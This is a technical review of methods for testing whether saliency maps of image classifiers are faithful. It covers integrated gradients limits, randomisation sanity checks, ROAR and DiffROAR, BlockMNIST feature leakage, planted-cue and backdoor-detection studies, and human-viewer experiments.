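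This is a statement about guarantees, so integrated gradients may still work on the networks that training produces. But errors don't require contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for random curves of the form axⁿ − x, the map's value and the slope differ in sign between a quarter and half of the time, under mild conditions on the baseline.

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because it has no baseline and isn't complete. For small enough changes to the input, the plain gradient always distinguishes a model that responds to a feature from one that does not. Any of these methods is also reliable for a linear model. Neither exception helps much with a watermark, since removing one makes a large change to the input of a nonlinear network.

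Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. They checked whether the maps could predict which direction of change raised the output and which pixels had unusually large effects. All the methods, including plain gradients and SmoothGrad, performed close to guessing, although the simpler methods sometimes did much better on tables of data. However, single pixels hardly affect an image classifier, and the smallest changes often left the computed output unchanged. A map could therefore fail this test and still locate a watermark made up of hundreds of pixels.

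Running the model repeatedly also escapes the theorem. If the output can't change faster than some known rate L, we can try n random values of the feature within a distance δ and see whether any of them changes the output by more than ε. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects an effect of that size with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect the effect of one feature with a probability of about 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may act together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels require roughly 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%. Testing one suspected watermark by painting over it takes far fewer runs.

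## Experiments that change the model or the data

The theorems about integrated gradients describe the worst case, and the networks people train may be easier to explain. Researchers can test this by changing something whose effect they know in advance, such as the weights, the labels or the position of an object, and seeing whether the visualisation changes as it should.

### Randomised weights and labels

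A map that explains a trained network should change when the network loses everything it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, one block at a time from the last layer back to the first, and recomputed the map for the same image after each stage. They used the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 and smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

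In its second test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, because its training labels had nothing to do with the pictures. Its saliency maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation stayed almost the same however many layers had random weights. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. After label shuffling, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation largely redraws the image.

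In maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after the weights in several blocks were randomised, and ranking the pixels by absolute value gave a similar order before and after. But the correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Multiplying by the image explains this. Suppose an image has two black and two white pixels, with values 0, 0, 1 and 1. The gradient is (3, −2, 1, −1) before randomisation and (−1, 2, −2, 1) after it. Gradient times input is then (0, 0, 1, −1) before and (0, 0, −2, 1) after. The signs have reversed, but maps of the absolute values show the same shape because only the white pixels are bright in both.

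A clear outline of an object is no evidence that a map depends on what the classifier learned, because even a plain gradient can produce one without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network that slides one random filter of 3 by 3 pixels over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform area all or none are active, so the derivative is the same everywhere, but at an edge only some are active and the derivative differs. An edge detector, which uses no network, also produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

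### When the task or the comparison decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that guided backpropagation may have failed the sanity checks because of the images used. An MNIST digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map of a trained network and a map of a random one could both mark the digit. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ.

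In one task, images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, small ImageNet pictures appeared in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. After a ResNet-18 had learned this task, both methods highlighted only the relevant picture, whereas with random weights they highlighted both pictures.

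Guided backpropagation therefore depends on what a network has learned, at least when the image contains several objects. But finding the right object is easier than showing which of its features matter, and the evidence consists of example maps. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between the methods, since both now pass.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that two kinds of test give conflicting rankings of the methods. Guided backpropagation does badly on tests that randomise the model's weights. But when the researchers blurred parts of an image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation's maps predicted that effect much better than those from plain gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

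One reason lies in SSIM, a measure of how similar two pictures look, which Adebayo and colleagues used to compare maps. For each small patch it includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within the patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, a covariance of 0.8 gives a factor of 0.80. Two unrelated patterns of noise have a covariance of about 0 and give 0.005. Maps of pure noise thus get the best possible score on the randomisation test, although they explain nothing. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, so SSIM can't separate their sensitivity to the weights from their noisiness.

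Another reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If the first 12 layers don't respond to a smooth surface, later layers can't either, whether their weights are trained or random. A faithful map should leave that surface dark in both cases. Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16 and made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network by its own rules. The maps still marked the outline of a fish and left grass and the surface of a lake dark.

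ResNets have connections that carry signals past each block, so randomising the weights in one layer may change the output little. Binder and colleagues found that a ResNet-34's logits before and after such a change were strongly correlated. A faithful map should then stay similar too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, a 2021 study, reports that the outcome also depends on how one draws the random weights. If a method's map doesn't change at all when the weights do, that is a good reason to reject the method for explaining a decision, but a larger change in the map doesn't make a method better.

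### A constant added to every pixel

A map should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second network for the same digits stored with values from −1 to 0. A unit in the first layer computes w · x + b, where b is the bias. Adding the shift in pixel values, m, to the image adds w · m to the result, so the second network uses the bias b − w · m to cancel it. The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every digit.

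In the four-pixel classifier, the uniform grey image now has pixels of −0.5 instead of 0.5. With a bias of 1.5, A's logit is still 0.75 and its gradient is still (2, −1, 0, 0.5). But gradient times input changes from (1, −0.5, 0, 0.25) to (−1, 0.5, 0, −0.25), so every nonzero value changes sign.

Kindermans and colleagues found that plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, while gradient times input did not. Integrated gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was black on each network's own scale, but not when it was the number zero, which is black on the first scale and white on the second. When the shift varied from pixel to pixel, the integrated gradients maps differed between the networks for every baseline tested. SmoothGrad gave identical maps only when the method it averaged did.

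Both maps could arguably be correct, since one compares the image with black and the other compares it with white. Still, the test shows that nobody can interpret such a map without knowing its baseline. Passing the test is weak evidence that a method is faithful to the model, since guided backpropagation passes it but fails the weight test.

### Deletion, insertion and unfamiliar images

Other tests check a map's ranking of pixels against the classifier's output. In a deletion test, a program removes the pixels the map ranks as most important first and records the classifier's confidence after each step. The map is better if confidence falls faster. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most important pixels first, so a fast rise is better. The usual score is the area under the confidence curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

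Removing a pixel means replacing it with some other value, and a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.5%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the first network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar. Because of this kind of failure, a map can score well on a deletion test even if it ranks the pixels no better than chance.

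Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, point out that painting the sky a uniform colour may change the answer of a classifier of cows and camels, even if the classifier normally makes no use of the sky. They define an explanation as the smallest set of pixels such that replacing all the others with values from a chosen distribution changes the output by at most ε on average. They prove that this set matches the informative pixels for the best possible classifier if the classifier is robust to this replacement and no informative pixel is redundant. The method fails without that robustness, so they fine-tune a copy of the classifier until it is robust. The copy closely approximates the original, but strictly speaking, the explanation describes the copy.

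In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen measured how much the replacement value affects a comparison of methods. They used a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. A transformer splits an image into patches and combines information from them in a step called attention, so a program can leave a patch out of that step instead of painting over it. The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for three of their seven methods and for a random order. None of the methods uses gradients with respect to pixels, but the test works the same way for methods that do.

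| Order of removal | Black | Scan's darkest value | White | Left out of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The black and white values lay far outside the range of values in the scans. With black patches, every method did about as well as a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. When the program left patches out of the attention step, all three methods did clearly better than random.

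Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each method's maps over the three classes, which removes class-specific information. Grad-CAM's area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random result, so most of its advantage came from that information. The classifier was only 57% accurate and the study covers a single task, so the best methods may rank differently on other classifiers or tasks. The effect of the replacement value is a more serious problem, because many studies report deletion scores for only one value.

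### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from random weights on the altered images. If the highest-ranked pixels were the informative ones, the new network should do badly. They trained five networks for each method and each fraction of pixels replaced. The table gives the networks' accuracy with 90% of the pixels replaced, on one dataset of food images and one of bird images.

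| Method that ranked the pixels | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random order | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Plain gradient | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1% | 65.0% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 15.7% | 9.2% |

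Removing the pixels that plain gradients ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Removing those ranked highest by SmoothGrad, whose maps look cleaner, reduced it even less. This was partly because the ranking put pixels with strongly negative derivatives last. Squaring the values before ranking them, so that only their size mattered, made the basic methods slightly better than random.

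The last two methods did far better. The first squares each noisy copy's gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over the copies. They are closely related, because

average of g² = variance of g + (average of g)²

For the derivative that switched between 3 and −3 in the earlier example, SmoothGrad gives 0 while both of these methods give 9. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, whereas the others removed scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing a whole region removes more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels. This may explain part of the difference, but they left the cause open.

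Because ROAR retrains the network, it measures how much information the remaining pixels contain for a new network, not which pixels the old network used. Hooker and colleagues give an example with 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label, but all 16 share a strong source of noise. They ranked the 12 uninformative features as the most important, which should be the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features. With retraining, it stayed high until they began removing the four informative ones. They take this as a reason to retrain. However, a linear model can use the uninformative features to cancel the shared noise, as with the suppressors in the previous section. The original model may therefore depend on these features, and retraining hides that dependence.

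The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map marks a dog exactly, the hole has the outline of a dog, and the new network can learn to recognise the outline. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 could learn a great deal about the class from the masks alone. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids this by deleting patches without regard to the image or its label, so the holes contain no information about the class. It does this in both training and testing, so the network is tested on a kind of damage it was trained on. It then checks whether the patches with the highest values on the map cause the largest drops in the output.

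### DiffROAR

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption that pixels with larger derivatives matter more to the prediction. ROAR looks only at the pixels a map ranks highest, so it can't compare them directly with the lowest. Shah and colleagues therefore trained one new network on images that kept only the top k% of pixels and another on images that kept only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero. Their measure is

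DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

If the top 10% of pixels give 60% accuracy and the bottom 10% give 70%, DiffROAR is −10 percentage points. A negative value means the pixels with small derivatives were more useful to the new network than those with large ones. A random ranking gives zero on average.

They ranked the pixels by the absolute derivative of the predicted class's logit and averaged the results over five runs. For small fully connected networks, DiffROAR was positive on SVHN, a collection of house-number images, but on Fashion-MNIST the ranking was mostly no better than a random one. Whenever they kept fewer than 40% of the pixels, DiffROAR was negative for a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a standard ResNet-18 on ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes.

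Robust networks did much better. Their DiffROAR was mostly positive and grew with the size of the changes they had trained to resist. On SVHN with 10% of the pixels, the robust networks scored about 10 to 30 points higher than the standard one.

The results were similar for gradients of the loss. Adding the same function to every logit doesn't change these gradients, so the freedom to add one can't explain the negative values. The results also held when the new networks had a different architecture or different training settings. But like ROAR, DiffROAR measures how useful pixels are to a new network, and the pattern of kept pixels may reveal the class here too. Testing whether a map marks what the original network uses requires knowing in advance what that network uses.

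### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which only one part of each image indicates the label. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The other, called the null block, always contains the same kind of square patch with lines through it. The digit is in the top block in half the images and in the bottom block in the rest.

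The standard and robust networks all reached 99.99% accuracy. Setting the null block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks weren't relying on that block. Yet the standard networks' gradient maps highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' maps highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the maps highlighted the null block because other images had their digit in that position, an effect they call feature leakage. The strongest evidence comes from a control they made, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always at the top and the null block always at the bottom. Standard networks trained on these images produced maps that highlighted the digit but not the null block. The null block itself was the same as before, so its lines alone can't have caused the earlier result.

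As with the empty corner in Birchfield's experiment, the maps may still measure sensitivity correctly, because drawing a digit over the patch would probably change the score. But they don't show that the network used the patch to classify the image.

*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) later tested the same images and found that leakage also appears in integrated gradients, even for adversarially trained networks. Smoother activation functions and a penalty on curvature didn't remove the leakage, so sharp bends in the network's function are probably not the cause.

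*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) still finds substantial leakage in a standard network with 99.17% accuracy. Fine-tuning with 20 cleaned images reduces the leakage, and directly correcting the network reduces it further. The paper treats leakage as a sign that the network relies on the null block, but Shah and colleagues' results from blanking that block are evidence against this.

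### A proof with ten coordinates

Shah and colleagues proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. Each image has d blocks. One of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. Every block also contains faint noise, and the last d/2 blocks contain only noise. The network has one hidden ReLU layer of unlimited width.

The theorem concerns max-margin classifiers, which separate the two classes by the largest possible margin for weights of a given size. If the noise level is below 1/(10d), one exists whose loss gradient has the same length in each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero in all the others. The gradient map therefore shows which blocks never matter, but not which block determines the label of a given image. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every max-margin classifier behaves this way, or that training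 always finds this one.

In the smallest example, an image is a list of ten numbers without noise. One of the first five is the label and everything else is zero, for instance

x = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

Adding up the first five coordinates classifies every such image correctly. The gradient of this sum is 1 for each of those coordinates and 0 for the rest, so it marks coordinate 3 no more strongly than coordinate 1. A linear classifier can't do better, because its gradient is the same for every image. A network with 10,000 hidden units could, but when Shah and colleagues trained one in the standard way, it also weighted the five coordinates equally. After training to resist changes of up to 0.35 per coordinate, the same kind of network marked only coordinate 3.

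The numbers suggest why. Lowering each of the first five coordinates by 0.35 changes the sum from 1 to −0.75, so the simple classifier gets the label wrong. A robust alternative ignores small values:

f(x) = Σᵢ₌₁⁵ [max(0, xᵢ − 0.35) − max(0, −xᵢ − 0.35)]

The same attack leaves coordinate 3 at 0.65, which contributes 0.30, while the others contribute nothing, and this function still predicts the correct label. At the original image, its slope is 1 in coordinate 3 and 0 in the others, so its map marks only the coordinate that carries the label.

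However, this map does not show that changing coordinate 1 from 0 to −1 would still lower the score from 0.65 to 0. The derivative for that coordinate is zero only because the function is flat nearby. So robust training can make a map show more clearly which part of the current image matters, while making it less informative about large changes elsewhere.

### Adversarial training with feature smoothing

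*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, from March 2026, examines how training affects other properties of the maps. Its starting point is a classifier of the form H(w · x), where H is a smooth function. The gradient is H′(w · x) w, so when the image changes from x to x′, the gradient changes by at most

max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

Less curvature gives more stable gradient maps. To reduce abrupt changes inside a deep network, one method blurs the feature maps after the first block, mixes the blurred channels and adds the result to the original features. It combines this with adversarial training.

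The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. The first row is each network's accuracy on unaltered images, and the other rows are averages over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal values and approaches 1 when a few pixels account for nearly all of the total. Instability is the change in the map relative to the change in the logits, so lower is better. The last two rows are scores from ROAD, a deletion test designed to keep the damaged images closer to ordinary ones. Higher ROAD scores are better.

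| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Sparsity, plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Instability, plain gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ROAD, plain gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ROAD, integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser. Adding noise to the image also changed them less, but the change was larger relative to the logits. Smoothing hardly reduced this relative instability on CIFAR-10. It helped more on Fashion-MNIST, where adversarial training raised the instability from 11.03 to 13.12 and smoothing lowered it to 11.77.

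The gains in faithfulness are modest and uneven. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, smoothing raised the plain gradient's ROAD score from 0.13 to 0.19, but accuracy with smoothing was 66.6%, compared with 96.3% for the standard network. On Fashion-MNIST, smoothing lowered the score for integrated gradients from 0.32 to 0.28. The three networks may also react differently to missing pixels, regardless of how good their maps are.

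### Whether a network processes class images like photographs

Class images need a different test, because there is no photograph to delete pixels from. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked in *Don't trust your eyes* whether a synthetic image of a class activates the same units inside a network as photographs of that class do. If a class image of a cat shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats.

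They used Inception-V1 and made images for its output classes with Olah and colleagues' method of 2017. For each layer, they ranked the units by activation and computed the correlation s between the ranking for a class image and the ranking for photographs of the same class. They then rescaled it:

(s − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s_same is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and s_different is the correlation between photographs of different classes. A result of 1 means the class image resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble each other. A result of 0 means it resembles them no more closely than photographs of other classes do.

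The similarity score was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, the activations for a synthetic cat were no more like those for a real cat than the activations for a photograph of a pizza would be. The score rose in the last third, but some similarity near the output is expected because the optimisation raises the class score directly. Other measures of correlation gave the same result.

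Geirhos and colleagues accept that a class image may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges. But they also found a mismatch in layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects, which makes it hard to claim that the image shows how the network normally recognises a cat. They tested only one network and one way of making class images, so newer methods might do better. Even if a class image activated similar units to photographs, that would not be enough to support the claim, because two images can activate similar units for different reasons.

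They also proved a limit on how well a unit's activations can be predicted from its extremes, however good the optimisation is. Suppose someone knows exactly which images give a unit its highest and lowest activation, and what those activations are. For an image with a single pixel, the activation might be 0 at black, 1 at white, and always increase as the pixel gets lighter. At mid-grey it could still be 0.1 or 0.9. Guessing 0.5 limits the error to half the full range, and for neural networks in general no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, even when the function is known to only rise, as in this example.

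Geirhos et al. and Kindermans et al. both show that someone who controls a network can make such pictures misleading while barely changing its predictions. For ordinary use, Geirhos et al. recommend using class images, together with real photographs that activate a unit, to suggest what the unit may respond to, but not to confirm it.

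## Experiments with planted cues and human viewers

BlockMNIST has a known answer because its makers chose which block held the digit. Planted-cue experiments apply the same idea to photographs and medical scans. Researchers add a mark, a blur or a background to the training images of a class, then train a classifier on them. They confirm that the classifier relies on the cue, usually by adding it to new images and seeing whether the predictions change. They check this because a classifier can ignore a planted cue, and a map that leaves the cue dark would then be correct. Finally, they test whether the visualisations reveal the cue, using a numerical score or human viewers.

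### Backgrounds that give away the label

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a small network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The background alone was enough for the network's decision. It gave the matching answer on 97% of pictures showing only the backgrounds, the same as its accuracy on pictures that included the animals.

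They compared 15 kinds of map with two ideal maps, using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the previous section. One ideal map marks the whole background evenly and leaves the animal dark. Plain gradients scored 0.62 against it and integrated gradients 0.70, while random maps scored almost zero. The other is the method's own map of the bare background, with the animal's area blanked out. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this second map, but high scores are easier to get here because each method is compared largely with itself. VarGrad scored 0.98 on this comparison but only 0.075 against the evenly marked background.

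The maps were less useful for finding mislabelled training images. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the map of one of these images looked much like its map from a network that had learned the correct label, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99.

In the same study, 54 people, most with machine learning experience, played quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs with a classifier's predictions and gradient-based maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One classifier was trained on photographs that showed each breed against its own background, such as beagles in a canyon. The table gives the average ratings.

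| Classifier | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Trained with planted backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

Plain gradients and SmoothGrad seem to have helped people tell the faulty classifier from the normal one, but those who saw integrated gradients rated the faulty one slightly higher. Most participants said that the faulty classifier's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected a classifier trained on random labels much more firmly, mainly because its answers were wrong. Everyone saw maps, so the study can't separate the effect of the maps from that of the photographs, which showed dogs on pasted backgrounds.

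### Suspected and unsuspected cues

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a cue that nobody is looking for. The cue was a small hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. They planted it in hand X-rays showing five stages of bone growth, knee X-rays showing five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

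They measured reliance on a cue that goes with class j as

P(answer is j after adding the cue, given that it was not j before)

For example, suppose a classifier assigns 200 unmarked hand X-rays to age groups other than pre-puberty, and pasting on the tag makes it assign 180 of them to pre-puberty. Its score is then 0.9. The researchers treated classifiers scoring above 0.85 as reliant on the cue, and those scoring below 0.1 for every cue and class as normal.

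They then used SSIM for several comparisons, three of which appear in the table:

- **Known cue:** a reliant classifier's map of a marked image is compared with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- **False alarm:** a normal classifier's map of a marked image is compared with the same ideal map. A high value is bad.
- **Unknown cue:** reliant and normal classifiers' maps of unmarked images are compared with each other. A high value means that someone who looks only at unmarked images is unlikely to notice a problem.

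| Images and cue | Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, tag | Known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, tag | False alarm | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Hands, tag | Unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Dogs, tag | Known cue | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, tag | False alarm | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
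| Hands, blur | Known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

These scores are less convincing when compared with the false alarms. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps matched the ideal map slightly better when the classifier did not use the tag. A tag that appears bright in the map is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on it. One likely reason for the false alarms is that a tag has sharp edges, which can show up in a gradient map even when a network has learned nothing. The ideal map is also dark almost everywhere, so any map that is mostly dark may score well.

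Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert someone who didn't know about the cue. The value of 0.75 for guided backpropagation supports this. The evidence for plain gradients is less clear, because 0.37 is only a weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. This could mean that the reliant classifier's maps look different, but maps from two normal networks might differ just as much, and the measure doesn't compare them. A simpler difficulty is that an unmarked image contains no tag for the map to mark. A map may still mark the empty corner, as in Birchfield's experiment, but a viewer would have to guess why.

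The blur was harder to detect, even for someone who knew about it. The appendix gives a much higher value, 0.70, for plain gradients on blurred hand X-rays in what appears to be the same comparison, so the size of this failure is uncertain. Even if a map correctly marked the background, a viewer could not tell from it that the background's sharpness was what mattered.

To check a suspected cue, the researchers advise making maps of images that contain it and differentiating the output for the class associated with it. Someone who doesn't suspect the cue has no reason to choose those images or that output. TCAV also depends on the user suspecting the cue, because it measures how a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the maps, but only when someone tested for those concepts.

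### What 200 people recommended

The same researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, again on a scale from 1 to 5. About half of the participants had trained a model before. The researchers warned one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw only the classifier's answers. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, or the training images that had most influenced an answer. The table gives the median ratings.

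| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Reliant, no warning | Reliant, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores gave the reliant classifier a median rating below 3. SmoothGrad had some effect even without a warning, since people who saw it gave the reliant classifier a median of 3, compared with 4 among people who saw no explanation. But people who rate a classifier 3 have doubts about it and might still use it. People who saw influential training images gave both classifiers a median of 3, so the images may just have made them more cautious.

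### Comparing a classifier with normal ones

Someone who doesn't know what to look for could compare a classifier's pictures with those of classifiers known to be normal. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, did this with 24 abnormal ResNet-50 networks and 12 normal ones that differed only in their random seeds. For each picture they computed

A = (average distance to the normal networks' pictures) / (average distance between the normal networks' pictures)

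Distance is LPIPS, the network-based measure from the tests of counterfactual images. If a picture is on average 0.6 from the normal pictures, and the normal pictures are on average 0.4 from each other, A is 1.5. A method detected an abnormal network if that network's average A over 50 ordinary ImageNet photographs was higher than that of every normal network.

They tested three kinds of map on their own, a combination of two of them, and caricatures. A caricature is an image optimised to produce an exaggerated version of a layer's response to a photograph, so it is related to a class image. The table shows how many networks the main methods detected.

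| Abnormality | Networks | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trained on images with altered textures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Class number printed in a corner | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| One class left out | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
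| Faces blurred | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A backdoor is a planted pattern that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever it appears. The methods did best on the first three types, most of which also lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, so a standard test would usually reveal them anyway. Some of the other results depended on which network the researchers used to compute the LPIPS distance. With three different networks, guided backpropagation detected four, one and five of the six backdoors respectively. The result for integrated gradients on printed numbers was the same with all three.

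Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the pictures could be used to identify the images on which a network behaves abnormally. For each abnormal network, they computed A for 40 ordinary images and 40 that should cause unusual behaviour. They then calculated the probability that a random image from the unusual group has a higher A than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. Every kind of map scored at least 0.94 for the backdoors. Integrated gradients, which had missed five of the six backdoors on ordinary photographs, therefore responded strongly once the images contained the trigger. This is consistent with the maps being more useful for checking a suspected cue than for discovering an unsuspected one.

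For printed numbers, integrated gradients scored between 0.77 and 0.85 when 10–50% of the training images had a number, but only 0.42 when all of them did. Denain and Steinhardt found this surprising. One possible explanation is that the network trained only on numbered images also behaved strangely on the unnumbered photographs used as ordinary images. For networks trained without one class, most methods scored close to chance on images of that class.

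These tests were easier than a real audit, because the normal networks were nearly identical and half the backdoors affected 30–50% of the training images. Denain and Steinhardt therefore treat success as weak evidence for a method and failure as strong evidence against it. They also cite 2020 work by Lin and colleagues in which most map methods failed to locate the triggers of more sophisticated backdoors.

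### Predictions and ratings

Another way to test whether a picture helps people understand a classifier is to ask them to predict the classifier's answer on a new image. Their predictions can be checked, so the result doesn't depend on how convincing the picture looks. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which maps from layer-wise relevance propagation improved people's understanding of a classifier but were of limited help in predicting its answers on new images. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large 2021 study by Giang Nguyen and colleagues, in which maps helped people no more than the most similar training images did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people struggled to notice the mistakes of a linear model of house prices when they could see its coefficients. Part of the difficulty is therefore in working out a model's behaviour from an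 explanation, even an exact one.

The March 2026 study *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* instead asked for the opinions of 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. They viewed plain gradient maps from standard, adversarially trained and smoothed adversarially trained classifiers without knowing which classifier each map came from. They scored from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that a map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it made them trust the classification.

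| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

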